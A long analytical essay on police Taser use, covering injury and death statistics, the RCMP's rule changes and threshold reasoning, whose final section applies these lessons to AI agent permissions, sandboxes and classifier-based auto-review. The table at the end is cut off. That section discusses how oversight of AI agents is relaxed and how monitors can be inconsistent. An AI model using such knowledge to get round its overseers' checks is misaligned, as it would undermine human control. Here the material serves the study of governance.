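The New Zealand Police Association reports one injury for every 75 Taser uses in 2024, while in Chicago more than a third of Taser incidents injured a suspect. Much of this gap probably arises because the New Zealand count includes Tasers that officers showed but didn't fire. If New Zealand officers fired in 8% of uses, as officers in England and Wales do, 75 uses would include about six discharges, or about nine at the rate in the small Whanganui sample. That would mean one injury for every six to nine discharges,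 which is much higher than one in 75 but still well below the Chicago figure.

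## Did injuries and deaths fall in total?

Most American research on Tasers finds fewer injuries, but it usually measures them per incident, so it can miss a rise in the total. Deaths count most toward total harm but are even harder to judge, because they are so rare that most studies could easily miss a change.

### Fewer injuries per incident

MacDonald, Kaminski and Smith (2009), in *Effect of Less-Lethal Weapons on Injuries in Police Use-of-Force Events*, analysed 24,380 incidents from 12 American police departments. After adjustment for other features of each incident, the odds that a suspect was hurt were 65% lower when officers used a Taser and 69% lower when they used pepper spray. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If suspects would otherwise be hurt in 40% of incidents, a 65% cut in the odds lowers that to about 19%. Tasers made no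 clear difference to officers' injuries, and pepper spray was associated with slightly more.

*A Multi-Method Evaluation of Police Use of Force Outcomes* (Smith, Kaminski and colleagues, 2010), the full report on this research, also looked at three departments separately. Suspects were less likely to get hurt when officers used Tasers in Miami-Dade and Seattle, but not in Richland County, South Carolina.

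*Comparing safety outcomes in police use-of-force cases for law enforcement agencies* (Taylor, Woods and colleagues, 2009) compared whole agencies instead of single incidents. It matched seven agencies that adopted Tasers with six that didn't, based on violent crime, police activity and size. The agencies with Tasers did better on six of nine safety measures. After adoption, suspects were injured in 26% of their use-of-force incidents, compared with 43% in the other agencies over a similar period. Suspects were severely injured in 5% of incidents in agencies with Tasers and 7% in those without, and officers were injured in 8% and 20%. Suspects' deaths, severe injuries to officers and officers' hospital visits did not differ significantly.

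After adjustment, the odds of injury to a suspect were at least 40% lower in the agencies with Tasers. In the other agencies, 43% of force incidents injured a suspect. Reducing those odds by 40% would lower the risk to about 31%, and force incidents would then have to rise by 38% to offset the reduction in injuries. The 20% rise among Chicago's patrol officers would have been too small to do that, but in Chicago the share of incidents that injured a suspect hardly changed.

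All these comparisons include only incidents in which police used force, so they can mislead if Tasers lead police to use force more often. If the added incidents mostly involve people who barely resist, they lower the injury rate, and the overuse that critics worry about makes Tasers look safer.

Adjusting for how much each suspect resisted should help, but the 12 departments recorded resistance so differently that Smith and his co-authors had to reduce it to a yes or no, which treated tensing an arm the same as throwing a punch.

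### Orlando and Austin

Smith and colleagues also followed two cities before and after they adopted Tasers, so here we can work out totals. The monthly incident figures below are their counts divided by the number of months.

| | Orlando, before | Orlando, after | Austin, before | Austin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force incidents a month | 31.0 | 49.6 | 123.4 | 96.5 |
| Suspects injured a month | 15.2 | 18.6 | 43.4 | 31.7 |
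| Suspects injured per 100 incidents | 49 | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| Officers injured a month | 5.4 | 3.3 | 25.8 | 17.6 |
| Officers injured per 100 incidents | 17 | 7 | 21 | 18 |

In Orlando, injuries to suspects fell by 24% per incident. A 31% rise in incidents would have cancelled that out, but incidents rose by 60%, so the number of injured suspects rose by 22%. The number of injured officers fell by 39%.

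But Tasers may not have caused all the extra incidents. If 49% of incidents would still have injured a suspect without Tasers, about 38 incidents a month would have injured 18.6 people. Tasers therefore raised the number of injured suspects only if they caused more than about 63% of the increase in incidents. We can't tell whether they did, because Orlando had no comparison group.

Smith and his co-authors used a statistical model to separate the effect of Tasers on the injury rate from the underlying trend. They estimated that Tasers reduced the number of injured suspects per incident in Orlando by 53%, a much larger benefit than the simple comparison suggests. If that is right, Tasers reduced total injuries even if they caused all the extra incidents. However, the estimate also implies that without Tasers, about 80% of incidents would have injured a suspect, compared with 49% before Tasers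 were introduced. That seems high, and the simple comparison may be closer to the truth.

In Austin, the number of injured suspects fell by 27%, but most of this came from a 22% fall in incidents. Police there used force steadily less often throughout the period, including before most officers had Tasers. The modelled fall in suspects' injuries per incident was 30%, again much larger than in the raw figures. Austin's records also include some incidents more than once.

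Even the gain for officers may depend on how many of them carry Tasers. In a student thesis at the University of Virginia, Podratsky found that giving Tasers to a select group of officers reduced officers' injuries from unarmed assaults by 38%. When all patrol officers got them, these injuries rose to 7% above the level without any Tasers. This increase is what we would expect if officers became bolder, but it conflicts with the result in Chicago, where fewer officers got hurt after patrol officers received Tasers.

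### Whether a puncture is an injury

A successful Taser shot usually leaves small puncture wounds. In *Safety and injury profile of conducted electrical weapons*, a study of about 1,200 people whom police had shocked, 83% of the mild injuries were punctures from the probes. Tasers can therefore seem to reduce injuries or increase them, depending on whether a study counts these punctures.

Smith and his co-authors excluded routine punctures where the records allowed, but counted probes that hit places such as the face or groin. They point out that some routine punctures probably remained in the data, so by their definition of injury, the true benefit of Tasers was larger than they estimated.

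In *Conducted Energy Devices (CEDs) and Citizen Injuries*, Terrill and Paoline (2012) counted the injuries police recorded, whatever the cause. They found that suspects in eight mid-sized agencies were more likely to be injured when officers used Tasers, even after adjusting for resistance and other factors. When a Taser was the only force used, 41% of suspects were injured, according to Medical Xpress (2012). Paoline defended the method by saying that "an injury is an injury", so a wound from a Taser should count if a cut from handcuffs or a bruise from a baton does.

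A later reply, *Quantum of Force* (2015), also appeals to consistency but reaches the opposite conclusion. It rejects counting routine punctures because researchers don't usually count the equivalent effects of other kinds of force. Which approach is right depends on what officers write down after a struggle, and this varies. For instance, Smith and his co-authors found that some agencies listed skin irritation from pepper spray as an injury, and they removed those cases as well.

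Terrill and Paoline also found that injuries were more severe in Taser incidents. Punctures seem a less obvious explanation for this, but the study's scale ranked cuts above bruises, so a probe wound recorded as a cut would have counted as worse than a heavy bruise from a punch. Terrill and Paoline also measured severity by hospital visits. Taylor and his co-authors likewise found that police took suspects to a hospital or clinic more often after using a Taser than after other force, but suggest that this may be a precaution. Guidelines from their organisation, the Police Executive Research Forum, recommend a medical evaluation for everyone who has received a shock.

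A puncture should count toward total harm, but only a little. The study of about 1,200 people found three significant injuries: two cases of bleeding inside the skull after falls and one of muscle breakdown. If each person's punctures counted as one unit of harm, the three significant injuries would outweigh the punctures of 1,000 people as long as each injury counted for more than 333 units. Many people would probably rate bleeding inside the skull at least that high. Neither way of counting includes the pain of the shock, which may be the main harm for most people who receive one.

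### What Tasers replace

Whether extra Taser use raises the number of injuries depends largely on what officers would otherwise have done. *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities* (Nielsen, Munkholm and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of real police incidents. The table gives the average share of people injured, weighted towards larger studies.

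| Kind of force | All studies | Higher-quality studies |
|---|---|---|
| Taser or similar weapon | 24.5% | 26.8% |
| Pepper spray | 20.2% | 6% |
| Physical force | 59.4% | 31.4% |
| Baton | 30.4% | 40.7% |
| Police dog | 43.4% | 95.7% |

Averaged across all studies, replacing 100 uses of physical force with Tasers prevents about 35 injuries, a benefit that about 142 additional Taser uses would cancel out. In the higher-quality studies, the same replacement prevents only 4.6 injuries, which 17 additional uses would cancel out. Replacing pepper spray with Tasers increases injuries even without any additional uses.

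These averages are a rough guide at best. The rates for Tasers ranged from 0 to 75.6%, and only two of the 19 studies explicitly excluded punctures. Officers also use different kinds of force on different people. Someone hit with a baton may have been fighting harder than someone pepper-sprayed, and might have been injured either way.

Petersen, Koper and colleagues (2024), in *Less-Lethal Weapons and Civilian Injury in Police Use of Force Encounters*, addressed some of these problems by examining severity and adjusting for the circumstances. They studied 2,348 incidents involving less-lethal weapons from 17 agencies between 2015 and 2019. They estimated how often people would have died or gone to hospital if officers had used the same weapon in every incident. The estimate was 4% for chemical agents (mostly pepper spray), 13% for Tasers and similar weapons, 16% for impact weapons such as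 batons, and 37% for dogs.

Precautionary hospital visits could explain part of the gap between Tasers and pepper spray, but the gap is still a reason not to assume that Tasers are milder. Officers in this sample used Tasers in 72% of incidents and chemical agents in 9%. The study left out incidents with only physical force, so it can't show whether Tasers are better than a struggle on the ground.

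### The first year with Tasers in California

The most worrying figures on deaths come from Lee, Vittinghoff and colleagues (2009), in *Relation of Taser (Electrical Stun Gun) Deployment to Increase in In-Custody Sudden Deaths*. They asked California police and sheriff's departments how many people had died in the five years before and after each department adopted Tasers. They defined a sudden death as an unexpected death in custody where officers had not used lethal force. They divided deaths by arrests to allow for differences in population and crime.

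| Deaths per 100,000 arrests | Five years before | Year of adoption | First full year | Years two to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden deaths in custody (50 cities) | 0.93 | 0.61 | 5.96 | 1.44 |
| Deaths from police firearms (21 cities) | 6.66 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 9.1 |

In the first full year after Taser adoption, sudden deaths were 6.4 times as frequent as before (uncertainty range 3.2 to 12.8), and firearm deaths were 2.3 times as frequent (1.3 to 4.0). Both rates then fell and were no longer significantly different from those before adoption. But they were still 55% and 37% higher, respectively, so we can't conclude that Tasers made no lasting difference.

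Lee and his co-authors suspect that officers used Tasers too liberally at first, and that some confrontations escalated until officers fired their guns. In UCSF's press release *First study to test real-world effects of stun gun use raises questions* (2009), the researchers suggest that departments then corrected this by changing their rules or techniques. This fits the threshold model if officers at first underestimated the harm a mistaken shock could do. They would have used Tasers on grounds that were too weak, then required stronger grounds as they learned what the weapon could do.

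The evidence for this account is thin. Departments in the wider survey averaged 2,921 arrests a year. If the 50 cities were typical, the rates imply one or two sudden deaths a year before adoption and about nine in the first full year. In the 21 cities with firearm data, deaths would have risen from about four to nine a year. A few unusual cases could change either result considerably.

The researchers also didn't ask whether anyone had used a Taser on the people who died. They reasoned that each city's earlier record showed how many sudden deaths to expect without Tasers. They also reasoned that a statewide trend in crime or drug use was less likely to explain the results, because cities had adopted the weapon in different years. But a city might have bought Tasers because local shootings were rising. Its firearm deaths would then be high around the time it adopted them and fall later, even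 if Tasers had no effect.

The timing gives some support to this possibility. Firearm deaths had already doubled in the year of adoption, while sudden deaths had not risen. If liberal Taser use caused both increases, we might expect them to start together. But some cities had Tasers for only a month of that year, so the difference in timing is not strong evidence either.

Missing data make the figures still harder to interpret. Of the 126 departments surveyed, 113 replied, but only 50 had data on sudden deaths from both before and after adopting Tasers. None of the ten largest American cities outside California supplied any. Lee and colleagues think cities with well-known Taser deaths were more likely to refuse to share data, which would mean the true increase was larger. Only nine cities had data for the fifth year, so the later decline may partly reflect which cities adopted Tasers early.

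Taylor and his co-authors found no significant change in deaths. In agencies that adopted Tasers, the share of force incidents in which an officer killed a suspect rose from 0.2% to 0.4%, while in the other agencies it stayed at 0.9%. But the study included only 44 deaths, too few to rule out a substantial effect.

Even a small change in deaths could determine whether total harm rises or falls. Suppose an agency has 1,000 force incidents a year, and Tasers cut the number of injured suspects from 430 to 310. If deaths also rise from two to four, total harm falls only if a death counts for less than 60 injuries, most of them minor, and few people would accept that weighting. Yet Taylor and colleagues could not distinguish a doubling of this size from chance.

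### Tasers and guns

Tasers could also save lives by replacing guns. The chief executive of Axon, which makes them, has promised to "make the bullet obsolete", according to *Fatal officer involved shootings following the use of TASER conducted energy weapons*. In interviews for *Technological innovation and police officers' understanding and use of force*, which covered three departments, officers said a Taser allowed them to hold back from firing a gun.

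The training experiment by Sousa and colleagues supports them. Officers with Tasers fired their guns less than half as often as the others. They also used pepper spray and batons less often against aggressive suspects, and treated passive suspects the same way the other officers did. This last result counts a little against the "lazy cop" hypothesis, but officers in a training exercise know someone is assessing them.

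Researchers have mostly failed to find the same drop in gun use on the street. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms* (Ba and Grogger, 2019) found no decrease in Chicago, and Lee and his co-authors found none in California. One likely reason is that Tasers sometimes fail. Smith and his co-authors cite research in which Tasers and pepper spray worked about 70–80% of the time. An officer who relies on a Taser against a real knife risks being stabbed if it doesn't work, a risk that is absent in an exercise. Shootings may also be too rare, as in Chicago, for studies to detect a moderate fall.

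The news organisation APM Reports found more than 250 cases between 2015 and 2017 in which American police shot and killed someone after a Taser proved ineffective. WCBE (2019) reported that this was about one in 12 fatal police shootings in those years. APM Reports also found that officers were less likely to rate newer Taser models as effective, even after accounting for how officers used them. Axon questioned the police data and replied that the newer models work just as well in its tests.

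These cases don't show whether Tasers increased or reduced deaths. Suppose officers use Tasers in 1,000 encounters in which a failure will lead to a fatal shooting, and the weapon fails in 250. APM Reports would find 250 deaths, no matter how many people officers would have killed without Tasers. If they would have shot and killed 400 of the 1,000 people, Tasers prevented 150 deaths. If they would have killed only 100, because they would have kept their distance and waited for help, Tasers led to 150 more deaths.

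In Vaughn, Greene and Klinger (2023), in *Revenge Effects and Electronic Control Weapons*, the unintended consequences of such technology are called "revenge effects".

Changes in the law can also be used to test whether Tasers replace guns. American appeals courts disagree about when using a Taser is excessive force, and they sometimes change their positions from one year to the next. UC Merced's *Judicial Decisions on Electronic Control Devices and Police Escalation of Force* (2024) describes how Monroe, Hatz and Eck compared police shootings before and after such changes with shootings in places where the law stayed the same. When courts became stricter about Tasers, police shot and killed more people, according to Poliscidata's summary, *Appeals Court Rulings on Tasers Linked to More Fatal Police Shootings*.

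This is some of the best evidence that Tasers replace guns in at least some encounters, because each ruling affects many police departments at once, but it isn't conclusive. Only a few courts make these rulings, so an unrelated rise in shootings in one large region could distort the result. Police also need to know about a ruling before it can change what they do. And even if stricter rulings lead to more shootings, giving officers Tasers for the first time may not lead to fewer, because officers who have trained with a Taser for years may rely on it in ways that officers who never had one do not.

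### Counting deaths after Taser use

Lee and his co-authors note that by 2008, reports had identified more than 300 sudden deaths in custody in North America that followed the use of a stun gun. This count does not show that the shocks caused the deaths, because the people who died may also have taken drugs, had weak hearts or fought several officers. To estimate the Taser's effect, we would need to know how many people received shocks and how many of them would have died if officers had restrained them in some other way.

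Studies that follow everyone who received a shock at least show how many people were at risk. Two of the roughly 1,200 people in *Safety and injury profile of conducted electrical weapons* died in custody, and medical examiners did not find that the Taser had caused or contributed to either death. With only two deaths, the true rate of death from any cause after a shock could plausibly be from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 170.

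Three people died in the incidents that Petersen and colleagues studied, two after officers used a Taser and one after officers used a dog. These deaths are not evidence that Tasers are especially deadly, because officers used Tasers in nearly three-quarters of the incidents. We would expect about two of the three deaths to follow Taser use even if Tasers were no more dangerous than the other weapons.

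Laboratory studies of Tasers have mostly found no significant danger to healthy adults. Nielsen and colleagues warn against applying these results to police use, because the volunteers were healthy and in safe clinical settings, and Taser manufacturers paid for several of the studies. The people police use Tasers on may have heart disease or drugs in their blood, and have often just been running or fighting. The National Institute of Justice's *New NIJ Studies Examine Police Use of Force* reports that an expert panel examined deaths after Taser use and still supported the use of less-lethal devices.

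Even a perfect count of deaths caused by Taser shocks would not measure the Taser's effect on total deaths. It would leave out people whom officers shot after a Taser failed and people who survived because an officer used a Taser instead of a gun.

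## Can rules keep a less harmful weapon from being used more?

A police department doesn't have to let officers fire a Taser on weaker grounds just because a mistaken shock does less damage than a mistaken shot. In the threshold model, total harm fell instead of rising when a rule held the threshold fixed. But a written limit may not hold, because the officer who applies it in the moment also has the most to gain from reading it loosely. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national force, loosened its Taser rule and then tightened it again, and it has yearly figures from both periods.

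### "Usage creep"

The RCMP adopted Tasers in 2001 under a restrictive rule and later relaxed it. The Commission for Public Complaints Against the RCMP, a civilian watchdog, looked for the evidence behind that decision and found none (*Final Report*, 2008). It warned of "usage creep", which seems to mean the weapon's gradual spread to less serious encounters. It worried most about contact mode, in which officers press the Taser against the body. When officers used only this mode, they applied it more than once in 40% of cases. The person tasered was typically an unarmed man aged 20 to 39 who seemed to have been drinking.

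Reports of Taser use rose from 614 in 2005 to 1,593 in 2007. The commission couldn't tell whether officers had become more willing to use the weapon, because nobody had tracked how many of them were trained to carry it.

The reports were also badly incomplete. At first, officers only had to record Taser use in their notebooks. The force introduced compulsory reports in 2002, relaxed the requirement in June 2004 and had restored it by June 2005. The commission checked the database against complaints from the public. It found reports for 24 of the 76 complaints about a discharge and for none of the 28 complaints about a threat to use the weapon.

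The share of reported Taser uses that were discharges rose from 72.1% in 2002 to 91.0% in 2004, which could mean that officers had almost stopped giving warnings or that they rarely reported them. Suppose officers discharge their Tasers 100 times and only threaten to do so another 100 times. If they report 32 of the discharges and 3 of the threats, the recorded share is 91%, although the true share is 50%. The 2004 peak also came in the year when the force relaxed its reporting rule and the number of reports fell by more than half. The rise is therefore weak evidence of usage creep. The commission's findings about contact mode and unarmed men are better evidence, though they come from the same incomplete reports.

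### The fall after 2007

In October 2007, Robert Dziekański died at Vancouver airport after RCMP officers shocked him with a Taser. That December, the commission recommended that officers use the weapon only on people who were "combative" or posed a risk of death or grievous bodily harm. The force rejected this and chose a lower bar, active resistance, which includes pulling an arm away from an officer. In June 2008, it limited Taser use to threats to officer or public safety. Since April 2010, officers have been allowed to use a Taser only if a person is causing bodily harm or they have reasonable grounds to believe the person is about to. Canadian criminal law defines bodily harm as an injury that is more than brief or trifling.

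The yearly figures come from *RCMP Use of the Conducted Energy Weapon*, the commission's report on 2010.

| Year | Reported uses | Threatened only | Discharged | Share discharged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 86 | 24 | 62 | 72.1% |
| 2003 | 570 | 68 | 502 | 88.1% |
| 2004 | 266 | 24 | 242 | 91.0% |
| 2005 | 614 | 97 | 517 | 84.2% |
| 2006 | 1,133 | 232 | 901 | 79.5% |
| 2007 | 1,593 | 454 | 1,139 | 71.5% |
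| 2008 | 1,123 | 554 | 569 | 50.7% |
| 2009 | 696 | 419 | 277 | 39.8% |
| 2010 | 597 | 393 | 204 | 34.2% |

Reported uses fell by about 30% in 2008, 38% in 2009 and 14.2% in 2010. Discharges fell faster, halving in 2008 and again in 2009, then dropping another 26.4% in 2010 to 82% below the 2007 level. Contact-mode discharges fell even more, from 698 in 2007 to 78 in 2010.

Officers also seem to have become more selective. Between 2007 and 2009, reported uses fell by 69% on people without a weapon and by 41% on people with one. A lower threshold should produce this pattern, because an officer is more likely to be wrong about the danger when the other person is unarmed. The difference was larger in 2010, but by then officers were reporting "perceived" weapons on the form, which may have led them to count more weapons.

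### What else could explain the fall

The strictest rule, the bodily-harm rule of April 2010, can explain only a small part of the decline in discharges. They fell by 935 between 2007 and 2010, and a drop of 862 had already occurred by the end of 2009.

The decline probably also began before the June 2008 rule. If officers had kept up their 2007 pace, they would have discharged their Tasers about 475 times by the end of May 2008. That would leave only 94 discharges for the remaining seven months, a slower pace than in 2009 or 2010. Officers more likely held back from early 2008, either because of the switch to active resistance or because of the outcry over Dziekański's death.

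The effect of publicity is hard to separate from the effect of the rules, but comparing provinces helps. The death and the public inquiry that followed both happened in British Columbia, so if local attention was the main cause, discharges should have fallen more there than elsewhere. They fell by 83% in British Columbia and by 81% in the rest of the country. The cause was therefore probably national, which could mean a change in the force's rules or national news coverage.

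The new reporting system is a poor explanation for the fall in discharges, because the force only tried it out in some places in 2009 and didn't adopt it everywhere until 2010, after most of the fall. Officers under scrutiny might also have stopped reporting some discharges. But threats had been the easiest kind of use to leave out, so it would be odd for officers who were hiding what they did to report 22% more of them in 2008, while discharges halved.

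The Canadian figures are good evidence that a police force can quickly reverse a rise in Taser use, but much weaker evidence that the wording of a rule alone can do it. The rules, the bad publicity and closer supervision all came within about two years, and no group of officers experienced one without the others.

### Who still faced a Taser in 2010

Officers didn't follow the new wording closely, at least when they drew the weapon without firing. The RCMP's manual counted drawing a Taser as use, so the bodily-harm rule applied to that too. Yet in 2010, officers described the person as cooperative or passively resistant in 15% of cases, and as actively resistant in another 19%. In most of the cooperative cases, officers had drawn the Taser as a precaution before entering a house or approaching a suspect. The commission asked the force to remind officers not to use Tasers on cooperative or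 passively resistant people. But the commission would have allowed Tasers for active resistance, which seems looser than the force's own rule.

Some of these displays probably prevented violence. The commission examined 352 cases in which officers drew a Taser but didn't fire it, and the person was resisting at least passively. It judged that the weapon had calmed the situation in 187 cases, or 53%. It relied on the officers' own accounts, though, and some of the people might have calmed down anyway.

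Once officers had involved a Taser, they discharged it at 39.5% of people who seemed emotionally disturbed, compared with 26.3% of others. A stricter rule can therefore reduce discharges while the remaining ones disproportionately affect vulnerable people, for whom a mistake may do more harm.

The commission had also wanted to keep Tasers away from most officers with less than five years' experience. The 2010 figures give this idea little support, since they show no sign that inexperience made officers quick to fire. Officers with at least six years of service discharged the weapon in 43% of their Taser incidents, compared with 30% for those with less. Experienced officers may have drawn it only when the danger was greater.

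### The return of the Taser

The low numbers didn't last. The RCMP's *2010 to 2019 Police Intervention Options Report* and its *2024 Police Intervention Options Report* describe the same bodily-harm rule, but Taser discharges rose from 212 in 2010 to 626 in 2019 and 938 in 2024. The police dealt with about 2.8 million events in 2024, close to the average for the 2010s, so a heavier workload doesn't explain the increase. The share of Taser uses that were discharges also rose, from 32% to 49%.

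These later reports count each use, while the commission counted incidents, so the two series don't match exactly. For 2010 they are close, at 212 and 204 discharges respectively. If they stayed that close, discharges in 2024 were roughly a fifth below the 2007 peak, while total uses, at 1,919, were above the 2007 peak.

The officers may not have lowered their standards. In 2010, only 2,860 of the RCMP's roughly 18,000 officers were certified to carry a Taser. Recruits now learn to use one in basic training, and since 2022 the force has replaced its old Tasers with a newer model. If four times as many officers now carry the weapon, each may discharge it about as rarely as in 2010. The bodily-harm rule limits when an officer may use a Taser, but not how many officers have one. In the threshold model, this is like keeping the threshold at 10% while the number of cases grows from 1,000 to 4,000,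 which quadruples the number of errors.

Similarly, in the United States, the National Institute of Justice's *Conducted Energy Devices* describes rules that allow Tasers in fewer situations than before, yet more than 15,000 agencies have adopted the weapons over two decades.

### Whether officers turned to other force

If Canadian officers stopped using Tasers but threw more punches, the people they arrested may have been no better off. Nobody can check this for 2007 to 2010, because the RCMP only began collecting reports on all kinds of force in 2010.

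From the average injury rates that Nielsen and colleagues calculated across all their studies, we estimate that a stricter rule reduces injuries as long as officers replace fewer than 41% of the avoided discharges with physical force. With the averages from the higher-quality studies, the limit rises to 85%. The Canadian restrictions therefore probably reduced injuries from police force, unless officers used physical force on most of the people they would otherwise have shocked.

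The later figures show what happened as Tasers came back.

| RCMP uses of force | 2010 | 2013 | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taser discharged | 212 | 238 | 626 | 938 |
| Taser displayed only | 452 | 500 | 711 | 981 |
| Pepper spray applied | 975 | 578 | 292 | 220 |
| Baton applied | 87 | 76 | 37 | 15 |
| Physical force | 3,372 | 2,314 | 1,425 | 1,312 |
| Shootings | 12 | 14 | 33 | 28 |
| Events in which officers applied any force | 3,555 | 2,598 | 2,295 | 2,403 |

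About half of the decline in pepper spray use and in physical force had already happened by 2013, when Taser discharges had hardly risen, so something other than Tasers must have caused that half. It is more plausible that Tasers replaced other kinds of force after 2013. From then until 2024, discharges rose by 700 a year, while uses of spray, batons and physical force fell by about 1,400. Some of the drop in physical force may also reflect reporting rules, because officers have to report milder holds only if someone gets hurt.

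The number of events in which officers used any force fell slightly over those 11 years, unlike in Orlando, where force incidents rose by 60% after Tasers arrived. Canadian officers seem mostly to have used the extra Tasers in encounters where they would have used force anyway. The strict rule may be the reason, since an officer who must expect bodily harm before using a Taser would often have grounds for other force as well. This is only a plausible reading of the totals, though, because there was no comparison group.

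Use of harsher options did not decline. RCMP shootings averaged about 16 a year from 2010 to 2013 and 24 a year from 2016 to 2019. There were 32 in 2023 and 28 in 2024. Between 2010 and 2019, the number of times officers drew or pointed guns rose from 2,147 to 3,109 a year, and bites by police dogs rose from 291 to 424. Shootings were less common around 2010, when Taser use was lowest, than later in the decade, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a shortage of Tasers had pushed officers towards their guns. But if officers met more armed people over the decade, both Taser use and shootings would have risen, and this could hide lives that Tasers saved.

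### Stricter rules and fatal shootings

American research gives more reason to worry that strict Taser rules lead to more deaths. *The Influence of Agency Policies on Conducted Energy Device Use*, a 2014 study by Ferdik and colleagues, compared police agencies in a nationally representative sample. Agencies with looser rules used Tasers more and had fewer fatal police shootings. The researchers say their design can't establish cause and effect, but they suggest that departments at least consider loosening their rules.

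Frequent shootings could instead lead to strict rules. A department that has shot several people may face lawsuits and protests, and then tighten all its rules on force, including the one on Tasers. The RCMP tightened its own Taser rule after a death. Strict rules and frequent shootings would then occur together even if the rules had no effect. However, the research on American appeals courts also links strict limits to more shootings, and this objection applies less to it because departments don't write the rulings. Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that strict limits on Tasers lead to some additional shootings.

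Even a few additional deaths would matter. In 2010, RCMP officers reported 23 people injured by a Taser, not counting routine punctures, from 213 discharges. At that rate, the 935 discharges that the force avoided each year, compared with 2007, would have caused about 100 injuries, most of them probably minor. If the restrictions also led to one additional death a year, many people would say that the death outweighed those injuries and the pain of 935 shocks, which would mean that the restrictions increased total harm.

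This comparison includes justified force. A rule that prevented mostly mistaken Taser discharges would look better on a count of errors alone. But an officer may lawfully shoot and kill someone whom a Taser would have stopped, and a looser Taser rule would have prevented that death.

A rule change can also have unintended effects. Rockwell, Bishopp and Orrick (2020), in *Do policy and training changes influence patterns of police use of force?*, studied a large police department in the southwestern United States that changed its Taser rule in mid-2015 and began training officers in de-escalation (calming a confrontation without force). They used an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend before a change and checks whether later figures depart from it. Reported use of force rose after the change.

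One possible explanation is that officers who could no longer end a struggle with one shock used several other kinds of force instead. Another is that the training made them report force more carefully. Rockwell and colleagues had no comparison group, though they point out that the city had the same mayor throughout and the same police chief for almost the whole period. They also couldn't separate the effect of the new rule from that of the training, since both began together. The result is a reason not to assume that a new rule will reduce force, but it doesn't show that stricter Taser rules increase it.

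### How a rule sets a threshold

The threshold model uses a number, such as a 10% chance of being wrong, but police rules don't contain one. Chicago's draft order of November 2025 instead describes the person and the danger, using categories such as assailants or people who actively resist and whom the officer reasonably believes to be armed and dangerous.

A rule like this excludes whole classes of cases, such as when someone only runs away, so the officer has many fewer doubtful decisions to make.

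In the remaining cases, the threshold depends on how an officer interprets "reasonably". An officer who is 95% sure that a man is dangerous and one who is only 60% sure may both call their belief reasonable. The second accepts a 40% chance of error, compared with 5% for the first. If cases are evenly spread, as in the model, the second officer makes 64 times as many errors while following the same rule. The RCMP's phrase "reasonable grounds" leaves the same room for interpretation, as do the instructions in its manual to warn people and try to calm them "where tactically feasible".

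One way to narrow the gap is to require officers to rule out milder options first. Chicago's draft does this for people who resist, but not for assailants. In 2009, the Braidwood Commission, the British Columbia inquiry into Tasers, proposed a rule covering everyone, under which officers could discharge a Taser only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that neither less force nor de-escalation would work. This would help ensure that Tasers replaced other force instead of replacing talk, although an officer in a hurry may sincerely believe that talking won't work.

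A rule can also limit repeated and prolonged shocks. Chicago requires officers to justify each shock separately, and the RCMP instructs officers in its manual to avoid repeated discharges and to stop each one after five seconds, unless the situation requires more. Limits like these reduce the harm from a single mistake and don't depend on the officer's judgement of the person's intentions. They are also easier to enforce, because the weapon records the time and length of each discharge.

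Training and supervision have to settle what a rule's wording leaves open. Ba and Grogger found that Taser use in Chicago halved around the time of the 2012 retraining. Supervisors who review individual reports can also tell an officer that a 60% guess was not good enough, but only if the officer files a report and honestly describes what he knew before he fired. The RCMP's early database lacked more than two-thirds of the discharges that people had complained about.

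## Do people give AI more freedom when its errors are cheap?

The RCMP cut its Taser discharges by four-fifths in about three years, and the later rise took more than a decade. The owner of an AI agent can change its permissions in a minute, for every copy at once. If people loosen control when errors become less harmful, they can do it much faster with AI than police forces did with Tasers.

### What carries over from police weapons

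A police department writes rules and an officer interprets them. Similarly, an AI developer builds a permission system, an owner chooses the settings, and the agent acts within them. There is discretion at each step, and together these choices determine how doubtful an action can be and still go ahead. A wrong action often harms someone who had no say in it, such as a suspect, a customer or a patient.

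The extra force in the City of London trial is probably a poor guide to AI, because the researchers suspected that people were provoked by seeing a Taser, and a rollback switch doesn't have that effect.

There are only so many officers, and each can deal with only one struggle at a time, but an owner can start a thousand copies of an AI agent overnight. In the threshold model, total harm eventually fell because the actor ran out of cases. Adding copies delays that decline because the owner can keep finding new work for them.

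Copies of an AI agent also share their mistakes. Suppose each of 1,000 officers independently has a 5% chance of misreading a certain situation. About 50 will get it wrong, and rarely more than 70. If 1,000 copies of one agent face the same situation, and their underlying model has a 5% chance of misreading it, usually none of them gets it wrong, but one time in twenty all of them do. Both groups average 50 errors, but the agents do more harm on average if harm grows faster than the number of errors. This could happen if, for example, a clinic can correct 50 wrong prescriptions in an afternoon but not 1,000. However, one correction fixes every copy, while a police force has to retrain its officers one by one.

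A program can apply a fixed limit exactly, whereas two officers may interpret "reasonable" very differently. But many developers now use a second AI model to judge whether an action should go ahead, and its judgments can be inconsistent. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* describes how Gomes and McPeak built such a model for Cursor, a popular coding tool. They ran the same cases repeatedly and looked for mixed results, such as a case allowed six times and blocked four times, which usually meant that their instructions were unclear.

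Agents also log nearly everything they do, so nobody has to rely on an officer filling in a form. But the logs don't show whether an action was an error, which was also the main gap in the police records.

### Freedom by design

Developers of coding agents say they allow more where mistakes matter less. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says that low-risk everyday actions by its agent Codex should be "frictionless" and higher-risk ones should stop for review. The central rule that Gomes and McPeak gave their classifier, the model that allows or blocks an action, was to be more lenient when the security stakes are lower. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that limits on the damage an agent can do may motivate its deployment, and that a tight perimeter lets people relax their oversight.

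These statements come from the people who set the thresholds, so they are better evidence of a motive than anything we can infer from usage figures. They don't show that anyone has made a mistake, because under the threshold model, an actor who bears all the harm should accept weaker grounds for less harmful actions.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user before it changed a file or ran a command. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which the agent could change files in its own workspace but had no network access by default, and permission requests fell by 84%. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* describes a similar change that lets Cursor's agent run sandboxed commands automatically, with fewer interactions. Cursor says this keeps security at the existing level.

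In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give a breakdown for Codex, based on use inside OpenAI. They call it illustrative because the proportions depend on the task and settings.

| What happened to 10,000 actions | Number |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
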